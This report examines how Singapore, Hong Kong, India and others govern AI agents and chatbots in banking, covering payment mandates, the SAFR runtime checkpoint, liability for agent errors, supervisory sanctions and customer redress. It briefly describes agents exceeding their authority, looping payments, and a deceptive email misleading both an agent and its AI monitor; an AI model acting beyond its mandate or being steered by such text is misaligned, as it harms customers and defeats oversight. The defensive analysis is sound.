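### A rent payment from start to finish

A customer who wants an agent to pay a daughter's rent in Perth every month must first give it a mandate, which is authority in a form that the bank's software can check. The mandate might allow payments of up to $2,500 a month to the landlord's specified account until the lease ends in June. An instruction such as "Look after my daughter's bills" would leave the model to determine what counts as a bill and give the bank nothing to compare a payment with. Goh reports that MAS drew a similar lesson from its first work on agents with industry, that instructions should specify the permitted actions and any limits and conditions.

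The bank then has to establish which agent is asking and whom it represents. An agent that logs in with the customer's password looks just like the customer, so the bank can't set narrower limits for the agent or block it without also blocking the customer. The telecoms group HKT (2026) plans to test an alternative, Agentic ID, in Hong Kong's sandbox. It would tie each agent to a verified person or company and give it a credential that others can check. The agent could use a zero-knowledge proof to confirm a fact about its owner, such as having passed an identity check, without revealing the data behind it. This should make impersonation harder, but it wouldn't prevent a correctly identified agent from paying the wrong amount.

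Spending limits reduce the damage an agent can do. The bank needs a monthly cap and a limit on the number of payments as well as a cap on each payment, because an agent caught in a loop could send $2,500 forty times. Software outside the model should enforce these limits, since a model doesn't always follow its instructions. Ravi Menon, the former head of MAS, asked why anyone would grant an agent "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager" (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). There is a case for tighter ones, since an agent can place hundreds of orders before anyone notices.

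The bank can ask the customer to confirm an unusual payment. The confirmation screen should take the payee, amount and fee from the bank's own systems, because a summary written by the agent would repeat any mistake the agent had made. The bank also shouldn't ask too often. A customer who has approved 40 correct payments will probably approve the next one without reading it, much as doctors in the messaging experiment sent faulty drafts unedited.

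The bank should keep a record of the mandate, the payment the agent proposed, the checks the software ran and any confirmation. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether the customer asked for the wrong thing or the agent misinterpreted the request.

Reversing an agent's payment is the weakest step, because instant payment systems in Singapore and Hong Kong move money in seconds and the sending bank usually can't take it back unless the recipient agrees. The bank can hold the first payment to a new payee for a few hours, which gives the customer time to cancel but also delays urgent payments, such as rent due that day. It can also suspend the agent at once, though that only prevents further payments.

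Automated trades can be binding even when a fault causes them. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led to automated trades with B2C2, a trading firm, at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed them. Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that Quoine had no right to do so. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known, because the software always responded to the same input in the same way. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so it is uncertain how a court would apply that reasoning to an AI agent.

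### Singapore's checkpoint between decision and payment

On 3 July 2026, MAS, financial institutions and technology firms published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper that begins to address these problems. "Runtime" means the moment an agent tries to act. SAFR places a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution.

Fintech News Singapore describes four components: the agent's identity, a store of the institution's controls, a "disposition engine" that decides what happens to each proposed action, and an audit log that shows any tampering. The engine can approve an action, reject it, send it to a person, or let it proceed with a flag for later review. For the Perth rent, a bank might approve the usual $2,000, allow a payment of $2,400 but flag it, ask an employee to check a payment to a new account number, and reject a payment of $20,000.

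A bank can build the checkpoint into the agent, so that the agent produces a record before each action, or install a gateway that intercepts what an existing agent sends to other systems. The gateway seems better for an agent from an outside supplier, because the bank does not have to rely on the agent to report its own plans. Either way, the checkpoint catches only what the bank has written a rule for. If the agent pays March's rent twice and the total is still under the monthly cap, the second payment will go through unless the bank has a rule against duplicates.

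The paper describes uses by Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, OCBC and Manulife, among other firms. Some involve routine payments and corporate treasury work. Others are further from moving money. For example, Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) mentions agents that review documents for compliance checks and agents that draft client materials for staff. A bank can learn little from those uses about how well the checkpoint would handle a customer's savings.

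SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not anticipate either. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS, when asked in August whether SAFR could become mandatory, did not commit either way. Charltons nevertheless advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, since MAS's earlier AI frameworks also began as voluntary work with industry and later shaped its supervision. This is sensible advice for a bank about to launch a payment agent, but it is less useful for predicting what MAS will require, since the FEAT principles are still voluntary after eight years.

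### What the October Guidelines expect of agents

MAS's Guidelines of October 2026 cover agents and other AI on the same terms and timetable. A bank that offers a payment agent therefore has until October 2028 to meet MAS's expectations for testing and monitoring it. The agent would probably rate high for reliance because it acts without waiting for a person. The bank is accountable for the agent even if another company built or runs it.

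This accountability is much less clear for an agent that the customer chose. The bank did not select, test or pay for the agent, and may not know that the customer is using it. Firms can raise the problem when MAS consults on further guidance for agents in 2027, but many more customers may be using such agents by then.

On 18 November 2026, MAS chairman Gan Kim Yong made safe agentic transactions one of Singapore's three national AI missions for finance. Agents must work within defined authority and limits, and institutions and businesses remain accountable for what agents do on their behalf (Chiang, 2026, *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*). Singapore will test practical uses in controlled settings, including payments with built-in conditions. For example, a condition could hold back the rent until the landlord's bank has confirmed the account holder's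 name.

The next day Chia announced a "Know Your Agent" protocol, a common way for customers' agents and financial institutions to exchange information they can trust. The name echoes "know your customer", the identity checks banks already do. A bank would learn who the agent is, whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, where it came from and how reliable it is. The bank would then decide what the agent may do and give it a separate secure channel, which would remove the main reason for sharing passwords. "We are at an early stage of agentic use," Chia said, but he thought adoption could grow quickly (Tan, 2026, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*).

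Reliability will be the hardest item to fill in. A bank can check a signature in a fraction of a second, but to learn how often an agent makes mistakes, somebody has to test it, and test it again when its developer changes the model. MAS has not yet said who would do the testing.

MAS is also setting up a sandbox with the new Future of Finance Institute. In one trial, a company's agent will watch its cash and upcoming bills and move money using tokenised deposits, which are bank deposits in a digital form that software can transfer under preset rules. In the other, customers' agents will make payments with digital money after the bank or payment firm has verified them. A company with a finance department is better placed than most households to write a precise mandate and notice a mistake, so good results in the first trial would be weak evidence about the second.

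### Hong Kong's ART framework and Project SAGE

According to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026), the HKMA presented its ART framework, which also covers agents, on 15 October 2026 and named a registry of material AI agents as a topic for a coming discussion paper, but did not require one. By then, more than 60% of the uses in the sandbox's second round had involved agents.

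The discussion paper followed on 2 November. It asked the industry about governance models for banks' agents, liability arrangements, a "know your agent" standard, and whether Hong Kong should have a central register of trusted agents, 智通财经 reported. The HKMA could use a register of material agents to see where one faulty agent could affect many banks. Banks could use a register of trusted agents to check which ones they can deal with. This would save small banks a lot of work, but customers might take an entry on the register as a guarantee.

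On the same day, the HKMA launched Project SAGE (Securing Agentic Finance with Governance and Enablement). Experts from finance, technology, professional services and universities will study possible uses of agents, ways to verify agents' identity and authority, standards that let different companies' systems work together, and the legal framework. EconoTimes lists personal shopping and payments, corporate purchasing and treasury work, and payments between machines as areas for study. SAGE has not produced any rules yet, and the HKMA has not said that any of these services is ready for customers.

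Hong Kong's financial secretary, Paul Chan, said at the same event that an agent can carry out a task, but regulatory responsibility stays with the financial institution that deploys it (Now財經台). This leaves the same gap as in Singapore, because when a customer brings their own agent, the bank has not deployed it.

Banks are testing agents in the expanded sandbox. The Hong Kong Government announced that the current trials cover account opening, payments, insurance claims and dealing with customers, and will examine how one AI system can oversee another's actions in real time. A second model might flag a payment that breaks no rule but makes no sense, such as a year's rent paid in one month. But the same deceptive email could mislead both models, so a bank would still need fixed limits.

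Some responses to the HKMA's paper concern customers' rights more than banks' controls. Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, which the researcher Kerry Thornhill submitted on 16 November, proposes a practical test of whether a customer can challenge an agent's decision, and applies it to a loan application. The test would matter to the market trader from the credit example if one agent misread the bank statements, a second scored them and a third sent the refusal. The trader would need someone at the bank who could trace the mistake to the first agent and correct it.

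The Hong Kong China News Agency reported on 4 September 2026 that the SFC was considering further guidance on AI. Brokers still appear to be waiting for the SFC to publish the guidance on more autonomous uses that it promised in November.

### Smaller banks

Smaller banks may struggle with model governance, as Lai reported, and agents add to the difficulty. A bank has to turn its policies into rules that software can apply, keep them up to date, and have staff available to review the payments that the checkpoint refers to them. If an agent proposes 50,000 payments a month and the checkpoint refers 2% of them, staff have 1,000 to review, some at night. A large bank can give this work to its fraud team, but a bank with 200 employees may have no night shift.

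A shared protocol and register would help establish identity, and a supplier could run the gateway. But if most small banks bought the same gateway, one missing rule could expose them all. A small bank can also limit its agent to payees the customer has paid before. This would still allow the Perth rent payment, and it would remove most of the payments that need a person's judgement.

### Who bears the loss

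Chia asked, "If agents transact incorrectly or beyond their instruction, who bears responsibility?" Chambers also lists liability for agents' actions among the legal uncertainties of 2026. Under existing rules in Singapore and Hong Kong, the answer is fairly clear in some cases, although those rules were written to cover transactions by people, including thieves, rather than by AI agents.

In Singapore, the main text is MAS's E-Payments User Protection Guidelines, which cover individuals and sole proprietors. A customer is not liable for an unauthorised payment that results from the fault of the bank or a supplier working for it, provided the customer has met certain duties, such as not disclosing passwords to third parties. A customer whose recklessness was the main cause of the loss has to bear it, and deliberately ignoring such a duty can count as reckless.

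Hong Kong's banks follow the Code of Banking Practice, an industry code that the HKMA endorses and expects them to observe. Under the code, customers are not responsible for direct losses from unauthorised transactions unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, for example by failing to safeguard their passwords.

No court or supervisor seems to have applied either text to an AI agent, so the answers below are probable outcomes.

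| What happens | Singapore | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own agent pays $20,000 instead of $2,000 | The bank, if it or its supplier was at fault | The bank, since the customer did not authorise that amount |
| An outside agent with the customer's password pays a fraudster | The customer, who disclosed the password | The customer, if sharing the password was grossly negligent |
| An outside agent exceeds a mandate that the bank had agreed to check | The bank | The bank |
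| An agent stays within its mandate but makes a poor purchase | The customer | The customer |

In the second case, the bank could also argue that the payment was authorised, because the customer had let the agent use the account. The third case depends on a mandate the bank can read, which the "know your agent" projects are meant to provide. These projects would therefore move some losses from customers to banks, and some banks may refuse outside agents for that reason.

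Neither text helps the customer in the fourth case, because both deal mainly with payments the customer did not authorise. If the agent booked the daughter a non-refundable flat that was within the budget but in the wrong suburb, the customer would have to claim against the agent's developer, whose terms may cap compensation at the subscription fee. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act and Hong Kong's Control of Exemption Clauses Ordinance let a court disregard some unreasonable caps, but few people would go to court over one month's rent.

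## How supervisors check and enforce compliance

Rules on who bears a loss help customers only if someone finds out what caused it. A customer who read that a transfer costs $5 but paid $25 may blame the receiving bank, and a rejected applicant never sees the loan summary. Supervisors can demand records that customers can't, but they still depend heavily on what firms choose to record and report.

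### How a supervisor learns what a firm's AI does

| Method | Who uses it for AI or technology | What the public usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | HKMA, SFC, RBI, Japan's FSA | Totals, without firms' names |
| Thematic review of several firms | MAS | Good and weak practices |
| Inspection of one firm | All of these supervisors | Nothing, unless a public sanction follows |
| Notification of a business change | SFC | Nothing |
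| Report of a serious technology incident | MAS, HKMA, RBI, OJK | Little beyond what customers noticed themselves |
| Audit | Firms' own auditors, and outside experts at a supervisor's request | Nothing |

Surveys are cheap and cover many firms, but they rely on firms to report their own AI use. A lender that doesn't know its document scanner now summarises bank statements will leave that use out.

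In a thematic review, a supervisor examines one subject at several firms, as MAS did with banks' use of AI in 2024. MAS has since inspected how selected banks and insurers handle retail customers' complaints. Its *Information Paper on Complaints Management Practices* (2026) sets out sound practices and areas where the firms should improve. Complaint handling matters for chatbots because a bank that files every complaint about a wrong fee under "charges" may not notice that many of them resulted from the same chatbot answer.

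An inspection of a single firm can examine its systems in much more detail. Inspectors visiting the bank with the fee chatbot, for example, can ask for its latest test results, draw 100 conversations at random and compare the quoted fees with the schedule in force on the day of each conversation. If 1% of answers are wrong, this sample has only a 63% chance of containing an error. The inspectors would therefore learn more by checking whether the bank's own, much larger tests were sound.

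The Indian documents describe in some detail the records an inspector should find. The FREE-AI committee's report (RBI, 2025) recommends that firms keep an AI inventory and update it every six months. The inventory would include the complaints about each system and whether the firm changed the system in response. The committee also wanted inspectors to use standard checklists for AI.

The RBI issued its final guidance on model risk on 3 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). Under the guidance, a board committee should approve every high-risk model, and the firm should review its risk ratings at least once a year. The firm should also have a supplier's model independently validated, even if the supplier provides certificates. Inspectors can request the documents that each of these steps produces.

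The June draft, RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), asked firms to log every change to a model and keep retired models in the inventory for at least ten years. It also asked them to include audit rights for the RBI in supplier contracts, so that the RBI could examine the work of developers it does not license. If the final text keeps these points, an inspector in 2035 could still find out which model read a market trader's bank statements in 2027.

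Firms must report some events without waiting for an inspection. Under MAS's notice on technology risk, a bank must tell MAS within one hour of discovering a severe malfunction or security breach, and send an analysis of the cause within 14 days. Indonesian banks must give OJK a first notice of a serious IT incident within 24 hours. These rules work better for outages than for wrong fees, since a bank may decide that an error of $20 per customer is not severe.

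The FREE-AI committee proposed separate reports for AI incidents, such as biased loan models, agents that exceed their authority and chatbots that misinterpret customers. A firm would describe what it observed, what went wrong and how it responded. Regulators would pool the reports so that other firms could avoid the same fault, an idea the committee took from aviation. The RBI's June draft did not require firms to report AI incidents to the RBI.

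Auditors do some checks between inspections. The committee recommended internal audits in proportion to risk, and outside audits for high-risk or complex uses. Its indicative ratings class chatbots as medium-risk and credit decisions as high-risk, so the loan model would need an outside auditor but a simple fee chatbot would not. The committee said an audit should cover the data, the model and the output, but left supervisors to decide how to assess each one. Until they do, two auditors could use different measures of fairness on the same loan model and reach opposite conclusions.

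### From a finding to a sanction

Supervisors usually start with a private letter that lists the weaknesses inspectors found and sets dates for fixing them. If the bank misses a date, the supervisor can order it to make the fixes, demand an expert's report or stop it from extending its chatbot to new topics. The next steps are wider restrictions on the business, extra capital requirements, fines and action against managers, although a supervisor can skip steps in a serious case.

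The response of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) to technology failures at DBS, which did not involve generative AI, shows how a supervisor can tighten its measures when problems continue. In February 2022, after customers had trouble using the bank's digital services for two days, MAS made DBS hold about S$930 million in additional capital. After more disruptions in 2023, MAS raised the additional requirement to about S$1.6 billion, then barred DBS for six months from new business ventures and non-essential IT changes. Unlike a fine, the extra capital stays with the bank, but the bank cannot pay it out to shareholders or use it to support more lending. DBS's board also cut the chief executive's variable pay for 2023 by 30%.

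In India, RBI inspectors found serious weaknesses in Kotak Mahindra Bank's technology in 2022 and 2023, including in its inventory of IT systems and its management of suppliers. The RBI judged the bank's fixes inadequate, and in April 2024 it barred Kotak from taking on new customers online and issuing new credit cards. It lifted the ban in February 2025. The RBI could do the same to a bank that cannot list its AI systems or control the companies that supply them.

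The main powers in the four jurisdictions are as follows.

| Supervisor | Largest relevant fine | Other powers |
|---|---|---|
| MAS | S$1 million for breaking a technology risk notice | Directions, licence conditions, extra capital, revocation, prohibition orders against individuals |
| HKMA | No general power to fine a bank for departing from a circular | Conditions, business restrictions, control over senior appointments, revocation |
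| SFC | HK$10 million, or three times the profit made or loss avoided if that is higher | Reprimand, suspension, revocation, bans on individuals |
| RBI | For a bank, ₹10 million or twice the sum involved if that is higher, plus up to ₹100,000 a day if the breach continues | Business restrictions, removal of managers, cancellation of the licence |
| SEBI | ₹10 million for a breach that has no specific penalty | Directions, suspension, bans on individuals |
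| OJK | Rp15 billion under its consumer protection regulation | Warnings, limits on products, removal of managers, revocation |

The fixed amounts are small for a large bank, ranging from a little over US$100,000 in India to about US$1.3 million in Hong Kong. The SFC's multiple could matter more, since a broker that earned HK$8 million from unsuitable sales through its fund assistant could be fined up to HK$24 million. SEBI's figure comes from an act that, in December 2025, the Indian government proposed replacing with a single securities code.

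Restrictions on business can cost a bank far more than any of these fines. Kotak could not recruit customers online for almost ten months, while the basic maximum fine for an Indian bank would hardly have affected its financial results. A supervisor that wants a bank to fix its chatbot will therefore get more attention by threatening to block the bank's next product launch than by threatening a fine.

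### The closest public cases

The public cases most relevant to the three examples involve older software, misused data or advertising. They show which existing laws a supervisor could use, but reveal little about how it would judge a language model's answers.

The closest case to the loan model comes from South Korea. In January 2025 the country's privacy regulator fined the payment company Kakao Pay nearly 6 billion won for sending about 40 million users' data to Alipay without proper consent. Alipay had used the data to build a score for Apple that predicted whether a customer would have enough money to pay. The regulator also ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model. The fine was about 200 times the maximum under Korea's AI Basic Act, and a lender could lose even more by having to delete its model. But the case was about consent, and the regulator did not decide whether the scores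 were accurate or fair.

In October 2024 India's RBI barred four finance companies, two of which lend largely through apps, from making new loans. It had found excessive interest rates and, for some small loans, poor checks on household income and existing debts. It lifted the bans within about three months, after the companies had changed their practices. The RBI can evidently stop a lender quickly because of how it treats borrowers, without first showing how the lender's software works. The RBI did not blame an algorithm in its published reasons, so the case is weak evidence of how it would deal with a biased one.

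For automated advice, an American case is more useful. In 2022 three Charles Schwab companies agreed to pay US$187 million over their robo-adviser. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), they had not told clients that the large cash holdings in their portfolios would reduce returns in most market conditions, even though the companies' own analysis showed it. Schwab profited from the cash. A bank whose fund assistant favours the bank's own funds would face a similar question. People chose Schwab's cash holdings, but a language model can come to favour the bank's funds without anyone intending it.

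The SEC has also acted against false claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined US$400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. The SEC relied on ordinary rules on misleading statements rather than an AI-specific law, and Asian supervisors have comparable rules. A bank that advertises its fund assistant as "personalised" should be able to show that the customer's circumstances change the recommendation.

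### What a harmed customer can recover

A fine goes to the state or the supervisor, so a customer who has lost money has to seek compensation separately. The customer normally complains to the firm first, then to an independent dispute scheme, and goes to court only if that fails or the claim is too large for the scheme.

| Jurisdiction | Scheme | Award limit |
|---|---|---|
| India | RBI ombudsman | ₹3 million for consequential loss, plus ₹300,000 for distress and expenses |
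| Singapore | Financial Industry Disputes Resolution Centre | At least S$100,000 a claim |
| Hong Kong | Financial Dispute Resolution Centre | HK$1 million a claim |
| Indonesia | LAPS SJK, the financial sector's dispute body | Depends on the type of claim and procedure |

In India, the RBI's *Reserve Bank – Integrated Ombudsman Scheme (RB-IOS), 2026* (2026) is based on four statutes and took effect on 1 July. According to Outlook Money, the process is free and the scheme sets no limit on the value of the dispute. It does limit compensation, and Canara Bank's *Salient Features of The Reserve Bank Integrated Ombudsman Scheme, 2026* lists the allowance for distress and expenses separately.

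If an Indian bank's chatbot tells a customer that breaking a fixed deposit carries no penalty and the bank then deducts ₹40,000, the customer can ask the ombudsman to make the bank return the money and pay for any further loss the deduction caused. The RBI's new guidance could help the customer, because the ombudsman must take into account the RBI's guidelines as well as its directions and regulations, according to The Siasat Daily's *RBI issues revised Integrated Ombudsman Scheme 2026*. The bank would have a weak defence if it had done none of the things the June draft says it should do, which are to cover customer-facing models in its complaints system, tell chatbot users that they are dealing with AI, warn them of its limitations and let them switch to a person.

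The ombudsman will be less helpful to the market trader who was refused a loan. Angel One's *RBI to Roll Out New Integrated Ombudsman Scheme From July 1, 2026* notes that the scheme excludes complaints about commercial decisions. Even if the trader could show that the lender had used false figures, the loss would be hard to prove, since nobody knows how much the stall would have earned with the loan.

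In Singapore and Hong Kong, the dispute centres start with mediation. If that fails, a Singapore adjudicator can make a decision that binds the firm only if the customer accepts it, while a Hong Kong arbitrator's award binds both sides. The HKMA looks into complaints about banks but can't order them to pay compensation. Indonesia's OJK can also take a firm to court on customers' behalf. This could be useful if a chatbot gave thousands of people the same wrong answer and each lost too little to bother claiming.

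The loss from a wrong answer can be hard to calculate. The customer who sent rent to Perth expected to pay $5 and lost $40 in fees, after turning down a transfer company that charged $12. The bank owes $35 if it has to honour its quote, or $28 if it only has to put the customer in the position they would have been in without the wrong answer, assuming the transfer company's price covered everything. In the bond fund case, the two sides would have to argue over what the retired customer would otherwise have bought. Customers also need to prove what the chatbot told them, so they would be wise to save the conversation. If the bank has deleted its copy, a dispute scheme should count that against the bank.

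A ruling outside banking suggests how courts might approach a chatbot's mistake. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812, including interest and fees, because its website chatbot had given wrong information about bereavement discounts. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

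The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a different result in a case that was widely discussed in January 2026. A general-purpose chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court held that this promise did not bind the developer, and dismissed the claim because the developer had taken reasonable care. The two rulings can be reconciled because a developer can't check everything a general chatbot might say, whereas a bank knows its own fees. A customer misled by a bank's chatbot therefore has the stronger claim, although neither ruling binds courts in Singapore, Hong Kong, India or Indonesia.

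### Whether to forgive a first mistake

The FREE-AI committee proposed that supervisors be lenient about a firm's first AI failure if the firm had proper safeguards, such as incident reports, analysis of what caused past failures, regular red teaming and independent audits. The supervisor would give the firm a reasonable chance to correct the fault before considering full action, including penalties. Firms would lose this protection if they repeated a breach, were grossly negligent or failed to fix a known problem.

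The committee feared that if supervisors punished every error, developers might restrict AI so tightly that it was of little use. It also thought firms would report incidents sooner if a full and prompt report did not by itself bring a penalty. The second argument seems stronger, because a supervisor may never hear about a wrong answer that no customer noticed unless the firm reports it.

FinBox, an Indian company that sells software to lenders, asked in a newsletter whether the RBI's ambitions for AI were so high that it would forgive costly errors. A financial firm's duty to compensate customers partly addresses this worry, but only for customers who know they have lost something. The refused trader may never find out about the mistake or claim compensation.

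It is also unclear what counts as a first mistake. If the fee chatbot repeats one outdated fee to 500 customers, the bank could count one incident where the customers might count 500. If it gets the transfer fee wrong in March and the deposit penalty wrong in June, the bank could claim leniency twice. A lender with 30 AI systems might expect leniency for each system's first mistake. A supervisor could limit these claims by counting mistakes by their cause. Two errors that occurred because nobody retested the chatbot after an update would then count as a repeat, even if they concerned different fees.

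The committee recommended lighter compliance duties for AI that makes small loans, for example under ₹100,000, to bring more people into the banking system. It singled out model validation as a possible deterrent to innovation, but still wanted lenders to be fair and to explain their decisions. However, first-time borrowers have little experience of credit and may not know how to challenge a refusal. Lenders could reasonably do less paperwork for these loans, but they should test the AI for bias at least as carefully as they would for larger loans.

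Supervisors already give firms time to fix problems, as the RBI did with Kotak, so the committee's proposal would mostly commit them to an existing practice. Firms could more easily predict what happens after they report a fault, but a supervisor would find it harder to act quickly when a first failure is severe. The RBI's June draft did not include the proposal. According to EconoTimes, the RBI has said that more AI-specific requirements may follow its December guidance, so the proposal could still be included later.

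### Whether private supervision works

Defenders of guidelines argue that banks follow them because the supervisor that issues them also controls the banks' licences. Critics answer that the public can't verify this when supervision happens in private. A customer can't find out, for example, whether an inspector has ever examined their bank's chatbot.

The DBS and Kotak cases give each side some support. Both supervisors used powers strong enough to change a large bank's plans, without going to court. But private pressure had not been enough at Kotak, where inspectors found serious weaknesses two years in a row before the RBI made its concerns public. DBS had more disruptions after its supervisor first raised its capital requirement, although large repairs to a bank's systems can take years.

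These cases can't show how often private supervision works, because the public mostly hears about the failures. If an inspector privately persuades ten banks to retest their chatbots and an eleventh refuses, only the eleventh is likely to appear in a press release. A long list of sanctions could mean that supervision is strict or that it failed to prevent problems, and a short list could mean that firms behave well or that nobody is checking.

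Wrong fees also attract less publicity than outages like those at DBS, so a bank is under less pressure to correct them before an inspector arrives.

Supervisors have good reasons to keep some findings private. If the HKMA published a bank's lower rating, worried customers might withdraw their deposits and turn a fixable weakness into a crisis. Firms might also tell inspectors less if they expected it to be published. These reasons apply much less to figures that combine many firms, or to complaints about chatbots. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority regularly publishes the number of complaints against individual firms without causing bank runs.

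The FREE-AI committee similarly recommended that firms publish, in their annual reports and on their websites, how they govern AI, where they use it and what complaints they have received about it. Regulators would set a common format. Without one, a bank could describe its principles at length and leave out the complaints. The committee also proposed a national record of AI use and failures, which would help supervisors and researchers see which kinds of system fail most often. Because the record would not identify firms, it would not help customers choose a bank.

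Repeating the measurements would better test the defenders' claim. The RBI could run its 2025 survey again in 2028 and check a sample of the answers by inspection. If the share of firms using AI that monitor for drift rose from 21% to 80%, that would be good evidence that firms act on guidance. A rise to only 25% would suggest that they need binding rules. MAS could do the same with its Guidelines after October 2028 and publish the share of banks that meet each expectation, without naming any bank.
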